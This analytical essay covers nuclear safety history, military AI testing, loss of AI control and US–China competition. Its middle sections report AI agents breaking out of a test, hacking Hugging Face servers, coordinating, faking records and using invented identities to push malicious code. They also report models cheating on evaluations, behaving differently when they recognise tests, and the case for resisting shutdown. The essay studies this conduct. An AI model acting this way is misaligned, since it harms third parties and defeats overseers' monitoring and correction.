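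Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and were more optimistic. These organisations had very few accidents for such dangerous work. Their leaders put safety first, and the organisations had backups for important equipment and people, trained constantly, and let junior staff stop an operation that looked unsafe.

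The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the record to support the optimists but found many dangerous incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, and raised an alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped the aircraft before they took off.

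Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed at Thule had been watching the base's missile-warning radar in case a Soviet attack destroyed it. If one of its bombs had exploded over the base, the United States would have lost the radar and the aircraft together, and commanders might have thought an attack had begun. He wrote that organisations learn less from such events than they should because people hide mistakes to protect their careers or their service.

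La Porte replied that his group had never claimed that good organisations have no accidents. This is fair, and it makes the two views less opposed than they seem. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues, more fundamentally, that both views confuse reliability with safety. A bomb that explodes every time someone presses the button is reliable, but it isn't safe if anyone can press the button.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme is good evidence that determined management can make a dangerous technology much safer. But its inspectors had clear standards and the power to keep a submarine in port. Sagan's argument applies more strongly to a crash programme, where managers who report a fault may delay the whole project and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking.

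### What near misses can tell us

No accident with a nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion. A defender of the American and Soviet programmes can reasonably count this as a success, though luck could also explain some of it. Suppose each of the 32 acknowledged American accidents had the same chance, *p*, of causing a nuclear explosion. The chance that none would is (1 − *p*)³², which is 5% when *p* is about 9%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk much above 9% per accident, but we can't use it to distinguish a 2% risk from one in a million. The evidence is even weaker because some of the bombs had no nuclear core on board.

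Near misses add information if investigators can tell how close each came to disaster. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the Goldsboro accident and concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. North Carolina had a narrow escape if such a switch would fail in one crash in ten, but the switch was a good last barrier if it would fail in only one in 1,000. Jones thought a short circuit could credibly cause it to fail as an aircraft broke up.

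Counting near misses is a poor way to calculate the chance of disaster, because a rise in the count may mean more danger or simply more honest reporting. But near misses are very useful for finding which barrier needs work, and engineers used them to design safer bombs. Our survival is weakest as evidence about disasters like the burning of the atmosphere, because nobody would have been left to record one.

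### Testing military AI

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth was far more relaxed about failure than the nuclear engineers were. The Department of War describes seven leading projects in which "failure accelerates learning". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the steps between finding a target and striking it. Each project had six months to show a first version to users.

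Despite the memo, federal law still requires realistic trials before full production of major weapons, and the Barrier Removal Board can't waive that requirement. But the military gets much of its AI as commercial software, which the law may not cover. A 2023 directive also requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but it is department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth had already roughly halved the office that oversees operational testing. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI may restore some of the testing that Hegseth wanted to remove.

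In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung criticise the memo's focus on speed and recall claims that laser-guided bombs in the 1991 Gulf War needed only one bomb per target. Congress's auditors later found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs. The coalition still won easily, so a weapon can fall far short of its advertised performance and still be useful. But commanders who believe the advertising may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

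There are already some documented failures. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's Maven system correctly identified tanks in images about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. In 2025 Reuters reported that one drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it. Current models are much better than those of 2024, and the boats failed in a test, where failures do the least harm. Both cases are good reasons to test systems in the conditions that troops will face.

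Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that weak safety standards could leave the United States worse off against China. Commercial models give enemies new ways to attack, such as tampering with the data or software used to build them. An unreliable model could also lead commanders to make serious mistakes. Khlaaf and West want elected officials and regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did for nuclear power. Engineers would then have to show that each system meets that limit in its intended use. Khlaaf and West argue that general AI benchmarks cannot show this, just as no single test could certify every kind of aircraft.

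This argument identifies a real danger but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because machines fail in different ways from people. Rejecting it makes sense for a nuclear power station, which can stay closed until it is safe. But a soldier under attack has to use whatever is available, and a missile defence that fails one time in 20 may be much better than none. The commander still needs to know the failure rate, so there is reason to test even when the standard is low.

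Showing that a system is very safe takes a lot of testing. The strictest industrial standard that Khlaaf and West describe allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To be 95% confident of meeting it, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. To meet Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into service, they would have to run 1,000 trials a day and start again with each new model. They could run that many simulations, but not that many field exercises, and simulations leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. The target is reasonable for software that drafts supply orders. For a system that chooses targets, the military could keep using an older, well-tested model while it tests the new one.

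## Whether developers can keep control of powerful AI

Unlike a nuclear bomb, an AI agent might try to get past its own controls, because much of what developers train it to do is find ways around obstacles. Engineers can work out how a bomb's switch will behave in a fire, but an agent may try something they never considered.

A new missile threatens the country it is aimed at, but a misaligned AI system would first endanger the country that built it. The system would start out in its developer's data centres, close to the software of the developer and its customers, making that country the easiest to harm. That country would also have the least experience to draw on, since nobody else would have dealt with such a system before.

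### From a bad reward to a system that resists correction

The argument that developers could lose control of advanced AI has several steps. Rendall and colleagues set them out roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't measure everything they want, so they reward a stand-in, such as passing an automatic check. Models sometimes learn to earn the reward without doing the job, which is called reward hacking.
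2. Training rewards what a model does, whatever its reasons. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour elsewhere.
3. Computing power, money and the ability to keep running are useful for almost any aim.
4. A system with the wrong aims therefore has reason to hide them, and to resist anyone who tries to correct it or switch it off.
5. If it is capable enough, it will succeed.

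None of this requires an AI to be malicious or conscious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison to people who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam.

Switching off a very capable system, as people often suggest, might not work, because it could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it on. It might also offer its services to a foreign government, a possibility that Rendall and colleagues take from the researcher Lukas Gloor. A country losing an AI race would have a strong reason to accept.

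The first step is well established. NIST, the US standards agency, links reward hacking to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning for complex work such as programming. The second step has some evidence. ITHome's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports that Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. The last two steps rest mostly on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet.

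### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents getting out of their developer's control. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The main one was an internal research model that the company never planned to release. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

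Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

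They soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the hacking. But they thought the scoring system would also check how they had got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

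Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined in. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission. A few refused. Others ruined their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the group, which an AI that protects itself at all costs would not do.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. The main victims were therefore OpenAI and another American company, as one would expect if the country that builds a system is exposed to its dangers first.

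OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The people who handled the July incident didn't understand its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
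| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Staff closed the known security gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection the next day |

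Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Besides pausing training, OpenAI locked away the main model.

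METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators also had to rely on AI models to read most of the records, and those models were often unreliable.

Fortune (2026) gives a milder account, quoting a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems fair, but the argument about misalignment doesn't depend on malice. The stronger reason for caution in interpreting the incident is that it supports only part of that argument. The agents cheated, took access nobody had given them and faked parts of their records. But in the cases METR saw, the deception was aimed at an automatic scorer rather than people, and OpenAI could still stop the tests once it understood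 what was happening.

### A second incident, in Britain

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

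Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because some of the Mythos agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. This makes the large difference between the models harder to interpret.

AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off some safeguards and set no explicit limits on what they could do online. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to complete without going outside it. But others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete it. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

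A publicity stunt is unlikely, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected one. OpenAI delayed its own research and admitted to embarrassing mistakes, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

### Whether safety work succeeds

Some models misbehave far more than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results:

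| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models didn't consistently try more often. The two models at the top of the Artificial Analysis capability ranking both cheated rarely, so a developer can build a frontier model that doesn't cheat often. AISI concludes that training methods, including alignment training, make a large difference.

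But Gray Swan compared finished products from different companies, which differ in much more than safety work. A fairer test would compare versions of the same model trained with and without particular safety methods. OpenAI's results come a little closer to this. In its hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target, and its successor, Astra, never did. Those are still different models, and OpenAI designed the tests itself.

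Good results on one kind of safety test are also a poor predictor of results on others. Gray Swan tried to hijack models by hiding malicious instructions in material they were reading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% failure rate, even though another Google model had come last on cheating. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models with public weights were generally easier to manipulate.

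Even a 0.8% cheating rate may be too high. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If each chance carried an independent 0.8% risk, an agent with 100 chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

Safety work probably reduces misbehaviour, perhaps by a lot. But the United States also has Google and xAI, and an agent from its least careful company could do the damage, so the best developer's record is a limited guide to how safe the country is.

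### Models that recognise tests

All these results are less reassuring if models can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but breaks the rules in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work. Testers would measure a 1% rate of misbehaviour, while the rate in real work could be 10%.

Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI says that its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra are limited in what they can show because the model can recognize tests, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognizes tests at significant rates and doesn't always mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had.

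A model that recognises a test may behave well only for show, though recognising the test doesn't prove that it is doing so. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, if it breaks rules because it thinks the people and computers it is attacking are imaginary. This may have happened in some of AISI's runs. In either case, testers learn less about what the model would do outside a test.

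Asking models about their behaviour doesn't help much. In AISI's experiments, models that had tried to cheat described the attempt as wrong less than half the time, and their reasoning often didn't mention it. Anthropic has also examined Mythos 5's internals and found signs that it represents an action as forbidden while carrying it out. Developers could eventually learn more from methods like this than from a model's answers.

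### The sceptics

The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can reason usefully about superintelligence, since by definition we can't yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but Fearon's point is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for racing, which depends on confident claims about what superintelligence could do in a war.

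In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will improve itself at an explosive rate. New ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances. Improving computer chips at their historical pace, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. One slow stage, such as building hardware or waiting for experiments, can also slow the whole process.

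METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is some evidence against Thorstad's view, although a doubling falls far short of an intelligence explosion. If he is right, developers will have more time to notice and correct misaligned systems, although the agents in July got out of control without being superintelligent. Slower self-improvement would also weaken the case for racing.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology", make what seems to me the most practical objection.

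Some argue that people can control AI without perfecting its aims, by limiting what it can reach, monitoring it and keeping ways to stop it, as companies already do to protect themselves from dishonest staff. They also expect organisations to withhold important powers from AI until it has proved reliable in smaller jobs.

Both incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, an attentive maintainer blocked the malicious code, and OpenAI's monitoring software would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had that software and didn't use it where it was needed, and its agents took powers that nobody had chosen to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reassuring for a country that uses such controls, but much less so for one that drops them to save time.

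### Studying the strongest models

Supporters of speed can reply that safety researchers need to study the strongest models. The events of July partly support this argument. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI learned from the break-in that its agents kept going on impossible tasks and adopted goals from one another. It is now training models to stop safely and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

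But this is a reason to study the strongest existing models, which a slower developer can do too. It would also have more time to study each model before the next arrived.

The break-in also complicates Abiri's answer that research can continue while a model stays unreleased, because OpenAI's main model was unreleased and the harm came from testing it. Studying a dangerous model safely requires strong isolation and monitoring from the start of training. OpenAI now also requires new models like Astra to pass an alignment check before its own staff can use them.

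### Repairing faults after release

The other reply is that developers can release a model, see what goes wrong and fix it. OpenAI's progress after July is the best evidence for this. In OpenAI's test, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. OpenAI could apply these measures without training a new model.

The first repair in July went much worse. Staff closed the security gaps they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The staff had fixed the software but hadn't changed the agents' tendency to look for ways around it, a problem that doesn't arise when repairing an ordinary software flaw.

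Developers also need control of every copy of a model to repair it easily, even when the faults are the common, visible ones that learning from use handles well. A company can update a model overnight on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that have been published or stolen.

### When a failure becomes irreversible

Some failures to control AI would be permanent. Abiri compares releasing AI that nobody can control to pressing "a button we cannot un-push", but overstates the risk by warning that a race guarantees such a release.

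A developer could lose control of a misaligned system that kept copies of itself running where the developer couldn't reach them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases from before the July break-in, judges that surviving a determined shutdown effort was well beyond the abilities any agent had shown. No agent on the list had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence of what it did. In July, agents went further and faked some entries in their records, but the steps they took to do so remained visible.

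A misaligned model that helped to train and test its successors might also pass its fault on to them, and developers would have trouble finding a checker they could trust. Keeping older, well-understood models and having people check important results would help, but both become harder as AI takes over more of the research and the work speeds up.

Some harm would be permanent even if people regained control quickly. Switching off an AI system wouldn't stop an epidemic it had helped to start or bring back a missile it had launched. This is a strong reason to keep AI away from decisions that could cause such harm, however well it does in tests.

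Finally, a country might become so dependent on AI that it couldn't switch it off without serious harm. An army that had replaced its planners and operators with AI agents would be nearly helpless without them in a war. The army could avoid this by keeping people trained to do the work. The US Naval Academy did something similar in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars in case satellite navigation failed.

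## How rival countries respond

A country that keeps full control of its AI can still become less safe if its rivals respond by arming, dropping their own safeguards or attacking. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that even countries that want peace can fall into this security dilemma because they can't be sure of one another's intentions.

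Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending, because even a peaceful government then has reason to strike first in a crisis. The dilemma also gets worse when other countries can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A coastal fort is clearly defensive, but a tank can be used either to defend a border or to invade.

Limits on most AI are hard to check because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for spies. But Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence to look very different from civilian AI, which would make a ban easier to check. That seems doubtful because the companies closest to the frontier also sell versions of their best models to the public.

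Racing can still make sense, but that depends heavily on what the rival wants. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that a country should build up its forces, even knowing that a rival will respond, if the rival is probably aggressive and the country couldn't otherwise defend itself. A build-up is a mistake if less threatening forces could have protected the country, or if it convinces a merely nervous rival that the country is an aggressor.

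### Do arms races lead to war?

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Michael Wallace, 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and started a long debate among researchers. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, but only three of the other 71. However, Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so most of the cases that ended in war came from the two world wars.

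Paul Diehl combined such pairs and measured build-ups differently in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983). War followed three of the 12 disputes in which both sides had been building up their forces (25%) and ten of the other 74 (14%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both studies looked only at disputes, so they couldn't show whether arms races make disputes more common. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead studied pairs of rival countries. They identified 71 arms races between 1816 and 1993 and found that the races made both disputes and wars more likely. Susan Sample's work suggests that the link largely disappears among major powers after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made their leaders more careful.

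It is hard to tell from this research whether arms races cause war, because governments that expect an attack also buy weapons. Britain did so in the 1930s, and its rearmament did not cause the Second World War. The research is a reason to take the danger seriously, but the United States can't use it to estimate how much an AI race would add to the risk of war with China.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, using a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies estimated in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

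The Soviet Union had about four of these missiles ready in 1961. The estimate had described how many Soviet industry could build, but many American politicians thought it described how many were being built. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union was building fewer than they believed.

The United States kept building long-range missiles anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary for most of the buildup, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

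The American build-up probably helped cause the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy publicly described how far ahead the United States was, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles much faster, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based ones than the United States.

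Some of the weapons the United States built did make it safer. Polaris submarines could survive a surprise attack, so they would have been worth having even against a much smaller Soviet force. The benefit of hundreds of extra land-based missiles is less clear.

Qian argues that Americans make a similar mistake about Chinese AI when they treat ambitions as achievements and resources as useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some well-known researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025.

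American agencies can test Chinese models once they are public, which gives them better evidence than guesses about Soviet missile factories did. But satellites can't show what an unreleased model can do, so a government worried about a secret Chinese programme may stay worried for longer than Kennedy's did about Soviet missiles.

### Several warheads on one missile

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The original reason was that many warheads could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. A 1972 treaty restricted those defences so tightly that this reason mostly disappeared, but the United States continued the programme.

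The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles about five years after the Americans. They were larger than the American ones, so they could carry more warheads. The largest, the SS-18, carried up to ten.

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy missile silo. If each of its missiles carries one warhead, it uses two missiles to destroy one, so attacking leaves it worse off. If each carries ten, one missile can destroy five silos. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18s with room for about 3,080 warheads, nearly three for each land-based American missile.

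American governments spent years looking for a way to protect those missiles. President Carter planned to move 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert. President Reagan dropped the plan, and the Air Force put 50 of them in ordinary silos, where they were as exposed as the old ones. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had these weapons.

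Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was safer in the end. The United States could still have used its submarines to retaliate after any attack. The Soviet Union kept more of its warheads on land and had just as much reason to fear a first strike.

American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet Union from putting multiple warheads on its missiles. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban that required inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production but not testing, which American officials thought they couldn't check. Still, the United States would have lost little by waiting, because having multiple warheads did nothing to protect its silos from Soviet ones.

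A similar problem could arise with AI that finds submarines. The United States relies on its missile submarines more than China does, so it could lose more than China if it developed such a system first and China copied it within a year.

### Giving up biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years without waiting for the Soviet Union. Both countries signed a 1972 treaty that banned the weapons but had no system of inspections.

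The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme instead. From the early 1970s it built a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. They worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax, including strains that resisted antibiotics. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk came from a military part of the programme. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

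Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, wrote that he believed this until he visited abandoned American facilities in 1991. The United States may have caused some of the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that it had used a double agent to give the Soviets false information about a secret American programme.

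The Soviet Union took advantage when the United States stopped developing biological weapons, but the United States was probably still safer for having stopped. It could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and an American stock of smallpox would not have protected anyone from a Soviet one, though vaccines might have. Stopping also meant fewer American laboratories that could leak and fewer experts who could pass on what they knew. The Soviet Union never used its weapon, and its program caused an epidemic among its own citizens.

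The case for stopping is much weaker for AI in general. A good hacking model can help its owner defend networks, so giving up the technology would mean losing some protection. The comparison works better for particular uses, such as designing pathogens. A model trained to do that would add little to American defences and could do great harm if someone stole it.

### What China wants from AI

Chinese policy documents emphasise using AI widely more than reaching superintelligence first. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as five years earlier. The government wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) adds that Beijing favours cheap models with public weights, which other countries can easily adopt.

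Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger claim from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government fears China and leaves the companies alone.

But some Chinese companies say they want AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, plans to spend money from a share listing on the same goal. VandeHei thinks Chinese leaders, like American ones, believe the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades.

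China's chip shortage may also partly explain its preference for cheap AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. If Huawei's chips improved enough, the government might become more interested in building the strongest model.

On balance, the public evidence suggests that China is competing hard but is not in a state-led sprint to superintelligence. That weakens the case for an American sprint under Glaser's test. China has the money and engineers to start its own if its leaders became convinced they were about to lose everything.

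China's leaders have their own reasons to want controls. The compulsory assessments of chatbots are largely about political content. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published version 2.0 of a voluntary AI safety framework, which lists loss of human control among the risks. VandeHei writes that the regime worries less about rogue AI than about AI turning people against the regime. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump in November 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. Xi may have meant control by the Communist Party. Still, a government that badly wants to stay in charge has good reason to fear an AI system that resists its operators.

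### The talks with Washington

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first meeting had taken place by late September, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described it. After Xi visited Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

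In November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That would be progress because it concerns the models themselves. The summit in Shenzhen nine days later produced a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

The understanding about human involvement in military decisions is also vague. Bessent said it covered "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. They also haven't decided which actions count as major or how much a person must do.

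ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that Trump and Xi have both resisted calls to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). The talks could therefore prevent some misunderstandings without slowing the competition.

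The United States is sending China mixed signals. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", but that it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also describes more frequent military talks on avoiding dangerous encounters. Yet three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

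American officials see the chip rules as a way to protect their lead, which Bessent calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials could easily see them as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker. Both sides can be sincere, which is the situation Jervis described.

### Preventive attack and sabotage

A government that expected to lose an AI race permanently might use force to stop it. Katzke and Futerman suggest that Chinese leaders could gamble on a limited attack against American data centres or chip factories, expecting that neither side would want nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most tempted to attack if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself extremely fast. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

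History gives some reason to doubt that a rival would attack a country to stop it from developing powerful AI. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb (documented by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson). President Johnson's government decided against it, even though China couldn't have struck back with nuclear weapons then, as it could now. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND also doubt that a preventive attack is likely in most circumstances (*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Before attacking, a government would have to think that the rival's AI would transform the balance of power, that an attack would delay it substantially, and that the retaliation would be bearable.

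*Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on the threat of milder sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals already have enough spies and hackers to make this threat believable.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison between sabotaging a rival's AI project and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack. A government using sabotage would have to act before its rival succeeded, on uncertain intelligence. If it waited too long, the rival might already have superintelligence, and if it acted too early, it could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

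Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise more practical objections in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Important progress may come from better algorithms, which are much harder to see than a new data centre. Developers can keep copies of their weights and code, and move the work to other computers after an attack. The two sides may also disagree about what would justify sabotage, so one could cross the other's line without knowing it.

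A supporter could answer that even an uncertain threat discourages some projects, and that repeated sabotage might buy years. Past cases only partly support this. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that was harder to find.

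Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both if countries rely on threats of sabotage and if the United States races for control of AI. They expect sabotage to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because it would slow development. A country might therefore be right to prepare for sabotage as a last resort, but it would be unwise to race on the assumption that mutual threats will keep the peace.

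### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Helping a rival avoid accidents takes fewer resources than threatening it, and is sometimes possible even between enemies. Jeffrey Ding studied nuclear examples in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) and argues that whether a country can help depends largely on how complicated the safety technology is. A rival can copy a simple device from a general description, but a complicated one requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which takes trust and may reveal military secrets.

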